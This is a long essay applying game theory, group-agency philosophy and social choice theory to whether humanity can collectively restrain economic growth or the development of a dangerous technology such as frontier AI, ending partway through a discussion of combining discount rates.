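# Can Humanity Act as a Single Agent? Collective Action and the Restraint of Global Growth

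## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Nobody has the authority to decide how fast the world economy should grow. About 190 governments set their own taxes, budgets and laws, and some eight billion people decide for themselves what to buy, what to make and how much to save. Yet people who argue about growth often talk about what "we" should do. Some say we should slow growth because the planet cannot bear much more of it, while others say we should speed it up because billions of people are still poor. Both groups use "we" to mean humanity, and treat humanity as something that can compare its options and choose one.

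The usage is at least half a century old. In *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an association of industrialists, officials and scientists, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) wrote that "if the world's people decide to strive for" a stable economy, their chances are better the sooner they start. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, used the same kind of "we" about a single technology when he told a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That "we" might mean OpenAI, the few leading AI companies, the US government or everyone, and different people would have to act in each case.

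Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces, which statisticians usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Growth compounds, so an economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Growth policy covers government choices that speed, slow or steer the growth of output and technology, from research grants and schooling to carbon taxes and bans on particular experiments. Restraint means giving up some growth, or some risky source of growth, to reduce a harm or danger that others share. A country that shortens its working week because its people want more leisure also gives up output, but it doesn't need any other country to agree. Restraint is harder because its benefits also reach people who gave up nothing.

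### Three kinds of restraint

The most sweeping proposal is to lower total output, or at least to slow its growth. In a commentary printed with *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's executive committee asked rich countries to slow the growth of their own material output first, while helping poorer countries grow faster. Today, degrowth economists hold the closest position. *Post-growth*, a 2025 review by Kallis, Hickel and other leading researchers in the field, describes degrowth as a planned, democratic effort to cut ecological damage and inequality. They think this would probably lower GDP, but that is not their goal.

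A narrower kind of restraint limits one harmful by-product, such as carbon dioxide. Output can keep rising if firms learn to produce it with less of the by-product, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative when emissions grow more slowly than GDP, and absolute when emissions fall while GDP rises. Kallis and colleagues accept that several high-income countries achieved absolute decoupling for carbon between 2005 and 2015, even counting the emissions from producing their imports, though many of those countries were growing unusually slowly at the time. They find no sustained case of absolute decoupling for the use of materials in general. Much of the dispute between degrowth and "green growth" is about whether decoupling can happen fast enough for a limit on the by-product to be sufficient. If it can't, a strict limit on the by-product also limits total output.

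One can also restrain a single dangerous technology and leave the rest of the economy alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing a technology's most advanced development so that safety work can keep up. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. A 2025 open letter went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. Someone could sign either text and still want the fastest possible growth in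 housing, energy and medicine.

People often treat these proposals as one, which makes it unclear who "we" are. Lower total output would require something of nearly every firm and household, while a limit on one technology might require something of very few people. Grace (2026) makes an extreme version of this point in *An easy coordination problem?* She notes that four of the people who seem caught in the AI race, while calling AI a huge danger, run AI companies, and she asks what stops them from talking to each other and to China's leader. Her argument leaves out investors, staff and firms that might enter later. Still, far fewer parties would need to agree than for carbon, so a failure to restrain carbon is weaker evidence about AI than it may look.

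### Why some want restraint and others reject it

The 1972 report rested on a computer model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution. When the researchers let existing trends continue in the model, growth reached its limits within a century, and the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable fall in both population and industrial capacity. Industry used up a growing share of the remaining resources until it collapsed, and services and the food supply collapsed with it. Many economists replied that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices encourage people to find substitutes and invent new technologies. Falling commodity prices in the late twentieth century seemed to prove them right, although, as Kallis and colleagues point out, the model's standard run did not show scarcities before the 2010s.

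Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, fitted a later version of the model to newer data and again got overshoot and collapse, with higher peaks that arrive a few years later. A refitted model ought to match past data, so it has to be tested against what happens next. In one early check, a blog post titled *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* found that the model's falling industrial output did not match actual production of motor vehicles, though that is only one industry. The case for restraint no longer depends much on resources running out. Its stronger form concerns damage, above all to the climate. Kallis and colleagues report that human pressures already exceed six of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which scientists think the Earth system stays safe for people.

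Catastrophic technology provides a different reason. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh worries that the growth in knowledge that makes people richer also gives them more ways to do irreversible harm. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. This estimate is a considered judgement, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Leigh's argument needs only the weaker premise that some technologies raise the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far. GDP figures do not account for this added risk.

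Opponents of restraint first argue that growth reduces poverty. The World Bank estimates that the number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, largely because East and South Asia grew. The fall has stalled, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that, without stronger growth per person, more people will live in extreme poverty in 2030 than today. The task of reducing poverty is far bigger with a higher poverty line. In Our World in Data's *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021), Max Roser notes that 85 percent of people live on less than $30 a day, after adjusting for local prices. He calculates elsewhere on the site that reducing poverty substantially by this measure would require the world economy to grow at least five-fold, even alongside a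 massive fall in inequality. Roser doubts that redistribution could replace growth, because most rich countries will not give even 0.7 percent of their GDP in aid.

Wealth also buys health and safety. Denmark was once as poor as Ethiopia is now. Since then, according to a passage by Roser quoted in NextDraft's *Something is Gotten In The State of Denmark*, average incomes have risen more than 25-fold and child mortality has dropped from over a quarter to under half a percent. Leigh, who worries about growth, agrees that richer societies built the sanitation and hospitals, and that they pay for the astronomers who watch for asteroids.

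These arguments conflict less often than their tone suggests. The poverty figures are a strong argument against a worldwide cut in output. They are a much weaker argument against the Club of Rome's actual proposal, which had rich countries slow their growth and poor ones speed theirs up, and they are hardly relevant to a ban on one kind of laboratory work. The conflict is hardest to resolve when a dangerous technology is also a main source of future growth, as many people expect AI to be.

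### Two countries, two games

Even if some restraint would leave the world as a whole better off, everyone may still choose not to practise it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why. The players in a game may be people, firms or countries. Each player has a set of possible actions, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is by that player's own standards. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

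Suppose two countries, A and B, can each restrain a polluting industry or let it grow. A country that restrains its industry loses 3 units of output and spares each country 2 units of damage. If both restrain, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A restrains, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2 without losing any output. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B grows |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
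| **A grows** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by growing whether B restrains itself (2 against 1) or grows (0 against −1). B reasons in the same way, so both grow and get 0 when each could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, growing) whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The trouble comes from an externality, an effect of a choice on someone other than the chooser. A gives up 3 by restraining itself and creates a benefit of 4, but 2 of the 4 go to B, and A has no selfish reason to count them. Clean air is also a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. B can therefore free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving A to provide it.

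Now suppose the danger is instead a technology that does its harm if even one country develops it. Each country still loses 3 by restraining itself, but restraint now achieves nothing unless both countries practice it, in which case it spares each of them 4.

| | B restrains | B grows |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A grows** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (1 against 0) and by growing if B grows (0 against −3). The game therefore has two equilibria, a good one in which both restrain and a bad one in which both grow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Doubt about whether B will restrain is what keeps A from restraining. Compared with growing, restraint gains A 1 if B restrains and loses A 3 if B grows, so it has the higher expected payoff only if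 A thinks the chance that B will restrain is above three in four.

The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, each country only needs to be confident that the other will show restraint, and inspectors or satellites might provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, even with perfect inspection, A learns only whether growing will bring 2 or 0. The payoffs have to change. For example, a penalty of more than 1 unit for growing would make restraint the better choice for A whatever B did. Thomas Hobbes proposed a remedy of this sort in 1651, with a sovereign strong enough to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds two others, which are removing the harmful option (by fencing a common pasture, say) and changing what the players want. It also notes that policing itself uses up resources, so punishment replaces a bad free-rider problem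 with a milder one.

It is often hard to tell which game the players are in. Axios calls the AI slowdown a classic prisoner's dilemma. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries face strong competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. But that is true in both tables, since restraining alone is the worst result in each. The games differ in whether a company or government that was certain of everyone else's restraint would still race ahead, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out to answer the common objection that the United States could not make sure that China was slowing too. Better monitoring would meet that objection in a stag hunt, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

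Whether climate change is a free-rider problem also depends on who the players are. It is one if they are nations that last for centuries, because every nation ends up worse off than if all had cut emissions. According to the encyclopedia, the problem is worse if the players are living individuals, because the old and rich pass the damage on to people who are younger, poorer or not yet born, and would gain nothing for themselves by cooperating.

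### From two players to 190

David Hume saw in 1739 that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each knows that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His central claim is that large groups tend to supply too little of the public goods their members want.

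In the pollution example, if one country's restraint still costs it 3 and produces a total benefit of 4, spread evenly over *n* countries, each country receives 4/*n*. The country that restrains itself gets back 2 when there are two countries, but only about 0.02 when there are 190. The world's net gain is 1 in both cases, while that country's net loss rises from 1 to about 2.98.

Equal shares are a simplification. A country that received more than three quarters of the benefit would restrain itself even if it had to do so alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some subgroup may also gain from providing the good even if only its own members contribute. Its members then have a collective action problem among themselves, and they cannot punish the free riders by ceasing to contribute without hurting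 themselves.

Olson thought social theorists were wrong to expect a group to act in its members' combined interests. Even if every person alive has an interest in avoiding catastrophe, it does not follow that "we", meaning humanity as a whole, will act to avoid it. His remedy was to give private rewards to those who take part, as trade unions do when they offer members cheap insurance.

The theory does not always hold. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that looked after shared resources without state regulation or private ownership. People also care about their reputations, and many dislike cheating. But in experiments this motivation to cooperate weakens as groups grow, and it is opposed by people's hatred of contributing when others benefit without doing so. Ostrom's evidence is a good reason to doubt that failure is inevitable,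 but a weaker reason to expect success globally, because it comes mostly from communities far smaller than the world.

### Three questions about "we"

An agent forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord says that humanity is not a coherent agent, but that the same is true of all collective agents, and people still talk sensibly about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This is a fair defence of asking what humanity ought to do. It is less helpful for working out who would do it, because a company has a board that can sign contracts and dismiss staff, and humanity has no equivalent. Some philosophers hold that companies and states can be group agents, with an agency beyond that of their members, but the conditions for this are demanding.

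Could humanity become an agent, even if it is not one now? The obvious way would be to form a world government, though someone could think that possible without wanting it.

Could humanity get the results a single agent would get without being one? Economists who model growth and risk usually imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses policy for everyone, and separate governments can be judged by how close they could come to the planner's choice. In the stag hunt, two countries that trust each other can match it exactly, because both restrain growth and neither gives up its independence. Ord's example of cooperation on this scale is the eradication of smallpox, which countries achieved together without a world government to order it. Restraining growth may be harder, since helping to wipe out a disease does not usually leave a country poorer than a neighbour that refused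 to help.

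## Whether a group as large as humanity can be an agent

Ord defends his use of "we" for humanity by comparing humanity with companies and countries. He grants that people disagree deeply about what humanity ought to do, constantly compete, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must, but he says the same is true of every collective agent. Whether the comparison works depends on what makes a company or a country an agent, and philosophers have given fairly exact answers to that question.

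### Two tests for a group agent

The best-known answer comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it as three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. None of the conditions requires a brain, so a group can meet them too if its organisation supplies the beliefs, the goals and the means to act.

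List thinks we should take this literally because it helps explain what some groups do. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. If we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, because calling them an agent explains nothing. Workers on strike also fail it, even though they act together.

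Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains why acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. Strangers on a beach form a human chain and save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but we can only guess what they would have done about a child on a crumbling cliff, based on what helpful people would probably think of. A company or a church has procedures for cases that nobody foresaw, "a plan, as it were, for making plans". Its members must knowingly go along with these procedures, though some may do so only because they need the wages. The group also needs a voice, which may come from a leader or a committee, to settle what it believes and intends. A group with such a voice can make promises, and an agreement to restrain growth would consist of promises.

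Carol Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, asks whether a group's members are committed to rational unity at the level of the group. This means trying to resolve contradictions among the group's beliefs, rank its aims, and work out what it would be best for the group to do given everything it thinks. Like a person, a group may often fall short of this standard and still be an agent, as long as it accepts the standard.

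One of Rovane's examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they pool their results and told them not to come to joint meetings with conclusions to defend. Rovane thinks the project then had a point of view that belonged to none of the scientists individually. A vote would not have produced such a point of view, because people may vote the same way for different reasons, which leaves the group with a decision but no reasons of its own.

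### A company, a state, the United Nations and humanity

A typical company passes both tests. Its accounts and forecasts work as beliefs, its strategy works as a set of goals, and its staff carry out what the board decides. If the board approves an expansion that would break the board's own debt limit, someone is responsible for noticing, and the board has to change either the plan or the limit.

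A state passes List and Pettit's test for similar reasons, since it has ministries that gather information, a government that sets aims and officials who act on them. Rovane's test is harder for a state to pass. She warns that her account is not a realistic model of most political decisions, or of decisions in any very large group, and that the further a group's practice departs from this account, the weaker our grounds for calling the group an agent. A government may subsidise coal and tax carbon in the same year because different ministers wanted different things. Still, a state has a budget, courts and a cabinet, which force it to settle some of its contradictions. It is reasonable to call a state an agent to a degree, and to treat the "players" in a game between countries as a useful simplification.

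The United Nations is a weaker candidate. Its charter sets out aims, and its staff produce reports and run peacekeeping missions, so it arguably meets the three conditions over a narrow range of matters. But its General Assembly can only recommend growth policies to governments. Its Security Council can issue binding orders, but only on peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Delegates mostly arrive with instructions from their governments, which is close to what Oppenheimer told his scientists not to do. Even where the United Nations does act as an agent, it is one more agent alongside the states, so humanity does not adopt a plan just because UN staff do.

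Humanity fails both tests. People have beliefs and desires about growth, but none count as humanity's, because no one has the standing to speak for humanity and no accepted rule determines what it believes or wants. Treating humanity as an agent would also lead to bad predictions. Most people would prefer to avoid severe climate change, and an agent that wanted to avoid it and knew its cause would presumably have cut emissions decades ago. Billions of separate decisions explain the emissions much better.

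Humanity's size alone doesn't prevent it from being an agent. India's government acts for about 1.4 billion people, and the world has fewer than six times as many. Rovane holds that every agent, even a single person, comes into being through effort and will, so on her view nothing in nature rules out an agent as large as the species.

The two tests weaken Ord's comparison of humanity with companies. List points out that a group agent may contain deep and lasting conflicts, even power struggles, and remain an agent. Disagreement therefore doesn't disqualify humanity, and showing that companies have it too doesn't show that humanity is an agent. A company whose directors detest each other can still close a factory because it has a procedure that turns their disagreement into a decision. Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent, with growing strength and poor impulse control, and says that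 we can pull back from the brink "if we choose". This comparison assumes that humanity can choose, as even a reckless adolescent can.

### What humanity is able to do, and whether it ought to

Ord's second defence is that the point of talking about humanity is to ask what we could accomplish if we acted together and what responsibilities we bear collectively. Those are separate questions. In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins says that humanity has abilities even though it is not an agent, but that it has no obligations.

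Collins thinks that humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable in much the same sense that a pianist and a flautist who have never met can play a duet, and gives three reasons. First, the members' acts are related. I can pollute by flying only because other people sell tickets and fuel, so the result is more than a list of what each of us could do in isolation. Second, the ability can be realised in many ways. If I can no longer afford to fly but somebody else gains the means to cut down a forest, humanity is as able to wreck the planet as before. Third, citing the ability explains outcomes. Suppose thousands of people happened to walk the same way through a forest over the years and so made a path. No walker could have cleared it alone, and they never formed a group agent, but we understand the path better if we know that people made it and that it wasn't a quirk of how the plants grew.

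On Collins's definition, a group that is not an agent can produce an outcome if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of behaviour across the group that would robustly secure the outcome. "Robustly" rules out success by luck. Fifty philosophers at a conference can each throw a dart at the bull's-eye, but they are not able to produce fifty bull's-eyes, because in most similar situations somebody would miss. A group can still be able to produce an outcome when its members are unwilling to do so. For example, humanity is able to bring it about that everyone who can touch their nose does so at 4 p.m. next Tuesday. Collins counts this as a merit of the definition, because it stops people from claiming they are unable to do something when they are only unwilling.

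By this standard, humanity can surely slow its growth. People could work fewer hours and build fewer factories, and the few developers of a particular technology could halt it just by stopping their work. But the standard is low, because a group can meet it when hardly any of its members will do their part, or even know what their part is.

Collins argues that a group which is not an agent cannot have obligations, because it cannot make decisions and only something that can make decisions can have obligations. To show that such a group cannot make decisions, she considers ways in which humanity might seem to decide. Every person on Earth might resolve to halt climate change, but that would be eight billion decisions, each under the control of the person who made it. If people argued on an internet forum until they all agreed, each person would still have made an individual decision. Or each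 might commit to act on condition that the others do, like two people who each say "I'll go for a walk if you will." Both statements help cause each walk, but not everything that causes an action is a decision to perform it. A driver who resolves to turn left if the car in front does has not made a joint decision with that car's driver.

The first premise is close to true by definition. If people adopted a rule that a majority's view counts as humanity's, Collins would say that they had committed themselves to rational unity, and humanity would then be an agent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which she supports mainly by arguing that obligations exist to guide action. We make demands of adults, companies and states and leave the decision to them, but we don't make demands of volcanoes or infants. Someone with a good excuse for breaking a duty may still owe an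 apology or compensation, whereas a creature that can't decide owes nothing, which suggests that it never had the duty.

Collins concludes that such duties belong to individual agents and are not held jointly, even though each person can make decisions. The shared problem still helps to determine what each agent's duties are. She asks us to imagine aliens ordering everyone, through a giant loudspeaker, to halt climate change. Each listener would feel that the order was beyond their power, and would still have to work out what to do. When someone says that humanity must restrain its growth, we should ask which governments, firms and people have to do what.

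### The case for obligations without an agent

Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, agrees that humanity is not an agent but defends the idea that it can have obligations. His main opponent is Holly Lawford-Smith, who doubts that a "we" that names no agent can have a duty. She relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". For example, a man locked in his bathroom has no duty to attend a demonstration, because he can't. She takes "can" to mean that one could try and would be reasonably likely to succeed, and she thinks only agents can do things in this sense.

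Wringe replies that "can" also has a plural sense, as when several people can lift a rock that none of them could lift alone. In his central example, a boat is sinking close to land. The crew could bring it in if all the passengers who can swim jumped out, but the passengers have no time to organise, and one swimmer jumping out alone wouldn't save the boat. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say that they had no duty because they couldn't have prevented the deaths.

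Lawford-Smith argues that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because each had good reason to distrust the rest. Wringe replies that they could have stopped him in the plural sense, if each had tried in the right way, and that we might blame a soldier who later felt no shame that they had not. He allows that if the soldiers had no duty to stop Hitler, fear, the risk of betrayal and not knowing what would work could explain why.

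Restraining growth looks more like the army case than the boat case. In the boat case, each swimmer can see what to do, and the shore is close. A government that gives up growth can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same, and nobody has settled how much each should give up. So the boat case is good evidence that some unorganised groups have duties, but weak evidence that humanity has a duty to restrain its growth.

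Wringe has a better argument for large groups. Felix Pinkert has proposed that people are jointly able to do something only if they have suitable beliefs about the steps required. Wringe points out that if a group's duties depended on such beliefs, anyone could reduce those duties by making people pessimistic. Persuading people that no climate policy will ever work would relieve them of the duty to try one. This seems right, and it's a reason not to treat widespread pessimism about cooperation as an excuse in itself.

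In a later paper, *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) argues that people can rightly feel a kind of collective regret over a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it. He takes this as a sign that groups without agency can have obligations. The argument would apply to humanity only if a suitable world body was a real possibility.

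Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together*, also defends joint obligations for people in unorganised groups, but she goes less far. She requires that the members be able, at least in principle, to combine their contributions intentionally. Wringe notes that she has denied that humanity as a whole has duties, because its members can't coordinate well enough. According to a passage that Collins quotes, she thinks citizens' obligations on large problems such as poverty will often be collective "only in a very weak sense". In that sense, the shared problem shapes what each person should do, which is nearly Collins's own view.

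In practice the two camps ask for similar things. If the passengers on the boat had time to organise, Collins would say that each had a duty to help form a group that could decide. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, adds that a member may hold back only if she reasonably doubts that the others will act and stands ready to act in case they do. Applied to governments, this would excuse a country that won't restrain itself alone, but not one that also refuses to negotiate or to say what it would do if others joined in.

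### Asking "what should we do?"

People may not need to form an agent if each of them can reason as though they were part of one. They have reason to try this because reasoning separately can go badly even when nobody makes a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory about how to act "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest is the standard example. In the pollution game, two countries that pursued their own interests each got 0 when both could have got 1.

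Parfit did not think this refuted self-interest as a theory of what is rational for one person, since each player still does better by defecting, given what the other does. He thought it a more serious objection to a moral theory, because a morality is meant for everyone to follow. Ordinary morality has the same problem. Under it, parents should put their own children first, but in some cases all the children end up worse off if all the parents do this. Similarly, if both governments in the pollution game care only about their own citizens, from a sense of duty rather than selfishness, they will both let their industry grow, and both sets of citizens will be worse off than if their governments had been less loyal to them.

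The economists Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden developed a theory of a different way to reason. The simplest illustration of what it adds is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise.

| | Other picks High | Other picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
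| **You pick Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nearly everyone picks High, and any other choice seems absurd, but this is hard to explain with standard game theory. High is my best choice if I expect you to pick High, and you will pick it if you expect me to. The same is true of Low, so both matching pairs are equilibria. The reasoning is circular as long as each player asks "what should I do, given what the other will do?"

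In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?", ranks the combinations of choices, sees that High and High is best for the pair, and does her part in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team reasoner sees that mutual restraint is better than mutual growth, and so restrains. If every government reasoned this way and agreed on what was best, they could match the choice of a single planner without a higher authority. Collins could accept this, since each player still makes her own decision.

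In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Olle Blomberg and Petersson hold that people have a collective obligation only if each can see the situation from the group's perspective and deliberate about what they ought to do together. Most adults can probably do this for a family or a crew, but it is more doubtful that billions can do it for humanity. Even if they can, each has to consider whether the others will.

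This difficulty is easy to miss in Hi-Lo, because it's so easy to believe that the other player will pick High. Bacharach allowed for it with a version of team reasoning in which the reasoner considers the chance that some members of the group are not reasoning as a team. In the stag hunt over a dangerous technology, a country that restrains itself loses 3 whatever the others do, and each country gains 4 if all of them restrain themselves. Suppose that each country reasons as a member of the team with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and that any country not reasoning this way goes ahead with the technology. With *n* countries, a policy of restraint by the team reasoners raises the expected total payoff only if *p* to the power *n* − 1 is more than three quarters.

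For two countries, *p* must exceed 75 percent; for four players, such as four AI companies, about 91 percent; and for 190 governments, about 99.8 percent. If all eight billion people had to refrain, each person's chance of failing to do so could be at most about one in 28 billion. Real people can watch each other and make conditional promises, so their choices aren't independent and the true requirement is less extreme. But they would still need a way to assure one another, and goodwill towards humanity does not provide one.

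Pollution is different, because each country's restraint does some good whatever the others do. In the earlier example, it adds 1 to the world's total, so a team reasoner who cared only about the total would restrain even if no one else did. But the benefit is spread over 190 countries, so her own country would lose almost 3. Sugden has argued that nobody has reason to act as a member of a team without some assurance that the others are doing the same, and few governments that acted without that assurance would last long.

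Team reasoners also have to agree on which outcome is best for the group. In Hi-Lo they can't disagree, since both players get the same payoff in every outcome. But India and Germany might each sincerely ask what humanity should do about growth and reach different answers.

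## Whether humanity's preferences can be combined into one

Even if every country promised to obey whatever humanity decided about growth, they would still need a procedure for turning their different answers into one decision. The obvious procedures can produce contradictory decisions, even when every participant is consistent.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose the world divides into three equal blocs, which rank three policies: fast growth, slow growth and a halt. Bloc 1 wants growth as fast as possible and likes a halt least. Bloc 2 wants slow growth, but it fears fast growth enough to prefer a halt. Bloc 3 wants a halt. Failing that, it prefers fast growth to slow, because it thinks the world is in a dangerous period and wants to get through it quickly.

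| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | Fast | Slow | Halt |
| **Bloc 2** | Slow | Halt | Fast |
| **Bloc 3** | Halt | Fast | Slow |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer fast growth to slow growth, and Blocs 1 and 2 prefer slow growth to a halt. A person with both preferences would also prefer fast growth to a halt, but Blocs 2 and 3 prefer the halt. Whichever policy humanity adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

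Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the result. If the blocs vote first between fast and slow growth, fast growth wins and then loses to a halt. If they start with slow growth against a halt, slow growth wins and then loses to fast growth. If they start with fast growth against a halt, the halt wins and then loses to slow growth.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

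- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Opinions about a halt, for example, can't affect whether fast growth ranks above slow growth.

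Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs of options fails the second. A points system that gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second fails the fifth. In the example, each policy gets 3 points. If Bloc 1 came to prefer a halt to slow growth, slow growth would drop to 2 points and fall behind fast growth, even though no bloc had changed how it ranks those two.

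The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others concluded that we should drop one of Arrow's conditions. However, Allan Gibbard found that if the group's ties need not be consistent with one another, the only procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which some set of people get their way when they agree and each of them has a veto. If the set includes everybody, the procedure is a unanimity rule, and 190 governments with a veto each would rarely agree to a restraint that seriously burdened any one of them.

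A more promising way out is to have people grade each policy on a scale from "excellent" to "terrible", which conveys more than a ranking does. The group then ranks the policies by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this procedure meets all five conditions, reworded for grades. But it works only if people in different countries mean roughly the same thing by "terrible". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's holds if their standards may differ greatly.

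### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Blocs can also disagree about facts. Suppose they all think the world should slow down if and only if growth is dangerous and slowing would help, and they then vote on each question.

| | Growth is dangerous | Slowing would help | So slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Bloc 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Bloc 3** | No | Yes | No |
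| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. For example, a world scientific panel might report that growth is dangerous and that slowing it would help, and governments might then vote against a slowdown. Honest votes by people who had never changed their minds could produce this result, though critics would suspect the governments of cowardice or corruption.

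List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When a group judges logically connected propositions, such as two premises and a conclusion that depends on both, no procedure can at once accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, give everybody equal weight, decide each proposition by the same rule using only people's views on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

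A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule the majority. It could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but it would then slow down even though two of the three blocs oppose slowing down. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and have a policy without agreed reasons.

Voting on premises can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. If there is a third premise, "we can afford to slow down", and each bloc rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, every premise has a two-thirds majority. The group then decides to slow down, although all three blocs are against it. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2008) proved a version of the theorem that weakens the requirement to judge each proposition separately but makes the group respect unanimous judgements. Under these conditions, one member still dictates the group's judgements.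 Mongin blamed the unanimity requirement, because people who all reach the same conclusion may have reached it for incompatible reasons.

### Plans that change as time passes

Restraint usually requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later, so a group also has to combine its members' discount rates, the rates at which they give a benefit less weight for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 1 percent, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same benefit today, and at 5 percent it counts for less than 1 percent as much.

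Suppose there are two equal blocs, one with a rate of 1 percent and one with a rate of 5 percent, and humanity values each future benefit at the average of the values the blocs put on it. A benefit *t* years away then has a weight of

½e^(−0.01*t*) + ½e^(−0.05*t*).

This weight shrinks at 3 percent a year to begin with, but the rate falls to about 2.1 percent after 25 years and 1.5 percent after 50. After 100 years the patient bloc still gives a benefit a weight of 0.368 and the impatient bloc only 0.007, so the combined rate is

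(0.01 × 0.368 + 0.05 × 0.007) / (0.368 + 0.007),

or about 1.1 percent. The patient bloc dominates decisions about the distant future because the other bloc hardly cares about it.

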